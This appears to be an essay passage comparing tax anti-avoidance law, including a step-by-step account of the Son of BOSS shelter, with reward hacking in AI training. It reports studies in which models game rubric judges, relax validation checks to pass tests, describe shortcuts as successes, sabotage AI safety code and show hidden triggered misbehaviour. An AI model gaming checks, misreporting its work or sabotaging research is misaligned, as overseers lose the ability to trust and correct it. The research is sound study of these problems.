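Better measurements and larger penalties do little to fix a gap in the rule itself. A factory that dilutes its waste water will pass an honest inspection, because the concentration is below the limit. A government can close such gaps one at a time, or it can let courts reject conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Tax law has relied on the second approach for about 90 years, partly because rearranging a transaction on paper is much cheaper than redesigning a chip.

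### A tax shelter in four steps

Around 2000, American accountants and lawyers sold a tax shelter called Son of BOSS to people who had just made a large profit. For example, someone who sold a business at a gain of $10 million would owe $2 million in tax at a rate of 20 per cent.

1. The seller buys a currency option from a bank for $10 million and sells the bank a nearly identical option for $9.9 million. A gain on one would almost cancel a loss on the other, so only about $100,000 is at risk.
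2. The seller puts both options into a partnership.
3. The seller counts the $10 million option towards the cost of the partnership share but does not subtract the $9.9 million obligation, on the ground that the bank may never exercise its option. A 1975 court decision gave this argument some support.
4. The seller disposes of the share for its real value of $100,000 and reports a loss of $9.9 million.

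The reported loss cuts the tax bill from $2 million to $20,000, although the seller has lost nothing except fees. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced in 2000 that it would challenge these losses. By March 2005 it had collected $3.2 billion in settlements from 1,165 people.

### Looking past the wording

The best-known American case on such schemes is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares worth about $133,000 in another business. If the company had given her the shares, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. Instead she created a new company, moved the shares into it under a provision for corporate reorganisations, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She then sold the shares and reported a capital gain of about $76,000, which was taxable at a lower rate.

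The court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and that Gregory had followed the steps in the statute. But it asked whether what she did, apart from the tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". The new company had never done any business, so the court treated the reorganisation as a disguised transfer and ruled against her.

Later courts disagreed about whether a transaction needed a real economic effect, a business purpose or both. In 2010 Congress required both where this "economic substance" doctrine applies. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The penalty for failing the test is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. Son of BOSS would fail because its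 two options nearly cancel out.

Such a rule can still apply when a patch fails, as a dispute with the telecoms company Liberty Global shows. The company had used a gap between the starting dates of two provisions in a 2017 tax law. The Treasury wrote a regulation to close the gap retrospectively, but a federal court struck it down in 2022 because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. In 2023 the same court ruled against the company anyway under the economic-substance rule, and Liberty Global appealed.

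Britain's general anti-abuse rule, adopted in 2013, protects taxpayers more. It covers arrangements whose main purposes include a tax advantage, but only if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether a sensible person could disagree. The judge considers whether the result fits the policy behind the law, and whether the scheme used contrived steps or exploited a shortcoming in the law. An independent panel must give its opinion before the tax authority can use the rule, and courts must consider that opinion.

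### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish a rule, such as a limit of 50 employees, from a standard, such as a requirement to act reasonably. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the main difference is when somebody works out what the law requires. Legislators do most of that work in advance for a rule, while a court does it for a standard after people have acted.

Rules therefore cost more to write and less to apply. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. The rule costs $900,000 more to write but saves $900 per case, so it is cheaper overall if there are more than 1,000 cases. Kaplow concluded that rules suit common situations and standards suit rare or varied ones.

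David Weisbach, another tax scholar, pointed out in 1999 that tax avoidance complicates this. If a rule taxes an unusual transaction too lightly, the transaction will soon become common. An exploit in training spreads the same way, and can go from 1 attempt in 100 to most attempts within a few rounds. A background standard lets legislators keep the rules simple, because the rules no longer have to cover every unusual case that someone might make common.

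Judging by purpose leaves firms less certain about what is allowed. Nvidia could calculate whether a chip was under an export limit, but not whether it respected the intent that Raimondo wanted to explain to companies. Cautious firms may abandon useful designs that a court would have allowed, while bolder ones may take risks in the hope of a lenient judge. The English diesel judgment also showed that the outcome can depend heavily on which court interprets the purpose.

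### Did these laws reduce avoidance?

Britain's tax authority estimates that the tax lost to avoidance fell by more than half between the mid-2000s and the late 2010s. The general anti-abuse rule probably explains only part of the fall. Britain had also required sellers of avoidance schemes to disclose them since 2004, and from 2014 it could make users pay the disputed tax before a court had ruled. The rule's independent panel did not publish its first opinion until 2017, when it found against a scheme for paying staff in gold bullion.

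Disclosure helped the government close loopholes sooner. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in 2012 that disclosure had helped the tax authority change the law and had altered the market for schemes. But sellers were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and the auditors found no evidence that fewer people were using them. Disclosure does not stop schemes if officials cannot keep up with them, and the tax authority had a backlog of 41,000 cases.

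A duty to disclose also needs a penalty large enough to deter firms from ignoring it. In 1998 a partner at the accounting firm KPMG advised colleagues not to register one tax shelter with the IRS, because he calculated that an average deal would bring in $360,000 in fees and risk a penalty of at most $31,000. In 2004 Congress raised the penalty for failing to report the most serious kinds of shelter to at least $200,000.

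Companies can game a duty to disclose. Since 2010, large American companies have had to report uncertain tax positions to the IRS if they have set money aside in their accounts in case they lose a dispute over them. Erin Towery, an accounting researcher, studied the effect using confidential tax returns and reported in 2017 that companies set aside less money but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Some had apparently changed their accounts to avoid the disclosure without changing their tax positions.

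### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Contracts, like tax codes, are hard to make complete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that developers misspecify rewards for many of the reasons that people leave gaps in contracts. Nobody can foresee every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time. Some things that matter are impossible to verify. People may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to have a court fill it later. On this view, faulty rewards are normal, and developers should plan for them.

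Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and since the reward does not depend on the vase, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with an equally short contract would walk round it. The worker knows that a court, an employer or other people would treat care for the vase as an implied term, and that he or she could lose money, a job or a good reputation for breaking the vase.

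Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside the reward. They do not think developers can solve this by writing down a community's values, which would be as hard as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase may be the right choice, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. The system has to work out what people would expect in each case.

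Language models have made part of this problem easier because they learn a great deal about human expectations from text. But o3 cheated on a task even though it could recognise that its plan went against the user's intention. The worker in the example can recognise the implied term and also has a reason to respect it.

The paper also uses a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test results may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. For AI, a weaker reward on an accurate measure can sometimes give a better overall result.

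### When a model is the judge

Developers can bring a standard into training by having a second model judge the answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, used one set of written principles for all tasks. Many developers now use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual formula:

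reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming a drug's main side effect, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and 2 for not inventing a dose. An answer that meets the first and last criteria but doesn't advise a visit scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7.

A model judge makes a standard cheap enough to apply on a very large scale. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, and grading of all kinds took 12.7 per cent of that, or about $330,000. But training now maximises the judge's score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models that score as true quality plus bias (consistent error) plus random error. As with monitors for cheating, the bias is the harmful part, because a model can learn that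 long answers, flattery or statements that the answer meets the criteria raise its score.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the judge had just started crediting. The table shows how often all three models on a reference panel rejected that credit.

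| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The weak judge often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

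Training with a strong judge did not fully solve the problem. When the reference panel had the medical rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

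This is much what Holmström and Milgrom would predict. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding faults or on checking that a statement was true. It is easy to list the facts an answer should mention and very hard to list every way it could mislead. The rubric had turned back into a set of rules, and the judge had discretion only over how to read each one. (The panel also consisted of language models, which may share some of the judges' faults, and the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline is a correlation.)

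Developers could drop the rubric and reward the panel's overall opinion, but the model would then start learning to exploit the panel. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a defence that needs fewer resources: ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step. Ignoring 30 to 50 per cent of them worked best, and a stronger judge then gave the model better scores on unfamiliar questions. Like a surprise inspection, this makes the check harder to exploit, but it does not cover anything the rubric leaves out.

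*MiMo-V2.6* limited what its judge could do. For some programming tasks, it multiplied the test result, 0 or 1, by the judge's scores for the solution and for the way the agent worked. A program that passed the tests and scored 0.8 and 0.5 would earn 0.4, while one that failed them would earn nothing, whatever its scores. For the other programming tasks, the judge compared attempts at the same task and moved credit from poor passing solutions to good ones. With these comparisons, models tended to write smaller changes that stayed within the request, whereas without them models increasingly hid errors and relaxed validation checks to pass the tests.

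The British anti-abuse rule has a similar structure, since it can take away a tax advantage that the ordinary rules allow but cannot create one. When a rule is combined with a standard in this way, an agent has to satisfy both.

### Asking models to report their shortcuts

A developer can also train a model to disclose its own shortcuts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to write a separate "confession" after each answer, and rewarded them for honesty regardless of how well they had done the task. Admitting to a shortcut therefore carried no penalty, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. American law encourages taxpayers to disclose schemes, but it only halves the penalty, and disclosure usually helps the government to close the scheme.

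Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that a small amount of honesty training can carry over to very different situations. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave the model a secret goal alongside its normal task, such as booking only one airline's flights, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When questioned, the trained model almost always admitted having a secret goal, while the original model never did. The trained model falsely confessed to one at most 1 per cent of the time.

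The training did not make the model less likely to carry out the secret goal, just as British disclosure rules did not obviously reduce the use of schemes. The goals also came from written instructions that the model could read back. A habit learned in training may be harder to report, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) warns that a model's self-reports can differ from its behavior.

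Without special training, models may describe a shortcut as a success instead of admitting to it. In *BAITBENCH*, agents recognised the shortcut but still described it as a success in 291 of 681 runs that involved reward hacking.

Ordinary training can also accidentally disrupt a model's habit of admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to admit when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained copies of it in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct answers. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Even changing the order in which the computer added numbers, which should make no mathematical difference, could greatly change a model's honesty.

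The average rate of admission fell only slightly, from 68 to 63 per cent, so the reward did not consistently teach the models to hide their failures. How honest each model ended up was mostly a matter of chance. Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, though this somewhat lowered the small model's success rate. They also found that a polite phrase with no clear trigger appeared in 0 to 90 per cent of answers after training, depending on the model. When they tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still used it perfectly after training. A duty to disclose may likewise last better if developers specify exactly when it applies.

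### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Developers can try to change what the model is inclined to do. Models from the same developer can differ a great deal. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 model versions the kind of programming task that Ozer and Nti had used, in which one test contradicted the instructions. Agents cheated in 64 per cent of attempts. The model version explained 44 per cent of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure on the agent explained only 5 per cent. The odds of cheating fell by about 71 per cent with each later year of release, although one family cheated often in every version. The study cannot show what the developers did differently.

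This matters more if cheating on tests can damage the rest of a model's behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in their 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They told a model about some possible exploits and trained it on real programming environments where those exploits worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

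One explanation is that a model learns from its original training text that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Rewarding the model for cheating then strengthens those other traits too. If so, changing what the cheating implies about character might prevent this.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this with inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the shortcut. The model still learned to cheat in almost every attempt, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent, apparently because learning to cheat with permission did less to encourage other misconduct.

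In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. They then tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. If this had worked, developers could have protected a model against later training that they did not control.

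The approach seemed to work at first. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own exploits. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents.

| Preparation before or during training | Misconduct score after learning to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25–0.36 |
| Documents that approved of reward hacking | 0.37–0.55 |
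| Instructions that allowed reward hacking | About the same as for models that never learned to cheat |

The scores average ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. In support of this, models trained on documents linking reward hacking to a particular ethical theory did favour that theory after learning to cheat. The experiment used one model and one set of problems, and far more documents might have had a different effect. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge such training by the model's stated beliefs.

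Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the bad behaviour can return after inoculation when a prompt resembles the one used in training. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they later gave the model the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6 per cent of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The figure was 21.6 per cent when the wrong answers used in training came from a different model. They trained the models on fixed examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so the rates may differ in practice.

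Adding good examples can also hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A developer who ran only the ordinary questions would have passed the model, much as regulators passed Volkswagen's cars.

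Inoculation permits shortcuts that judging by purpose would punish, but a developer can still use both. It can remove the exploits it finds and use inoculation to limit the harm from those it misses.

Xiaomi's developers took a more direct approach with *MiMo-V2.6*. They collected cases in which an early version had cheated and used them to make training examples. In these examples, the model recognises the faulty reasoning, corrects it and continues with the task it was given. They report that this improved the model's alignment, but they give no separate figure for its effect. They also combined the examples with other defences, so the low rate of cheating in the final run does not show how much the examples helped.

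### Professional duty and reputation

The closest parallel in business is trying to influence the people inside firms. Accountants and lawyers learn professional duties and can lose their licences for breaking them. Yet members of both professions designed and sold tax shelters such as Son of BOSS. KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients claim at least $11 billion in false losses, and paid $456 million to avoid prosecution. Professional training may have stopped other firms from selling such shelters, but it did not stop enough of them.

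Reputation has somewhat better support as a deterrent. In a survey of nearly 600 corporate tax executives, published by John Graham and colleagues in 2014, 69 per cent called it an important reason for rejecting a tax strategy, though executives have an obvious reason to give that answer. Also in 2014, John Gallemore and colleagues found little evidence that companies publicly accused of using tax shelters lost sales in the long term or replaced their chief executives as a result. However, the companies that risked using shelters may have been those with the least to lose from being accused.

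Public pressure can work when it is specific. In 2010 the charity ActionAid named large British companies that had not published the full lists of subsidiaries required by law. Scott Dyreng and colleagues found that these companies then disclosed more, used fewer subsidiaries in tax havens and avoided less tax than similar companies that had already complied. This looks more like a response to being watched than a change of values.

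An experiment with bank employees comes closer to inoculation, because it changed the role people had in mind. Alain Cohn and colleagues asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with money for each success. Those who had first answered questions about their leisure time reported success in 51.6 per cent of tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2 per cent. But when Zoe Rahwan and colleagues repeated the experiment with bankers in other countries, they did not find this effect.
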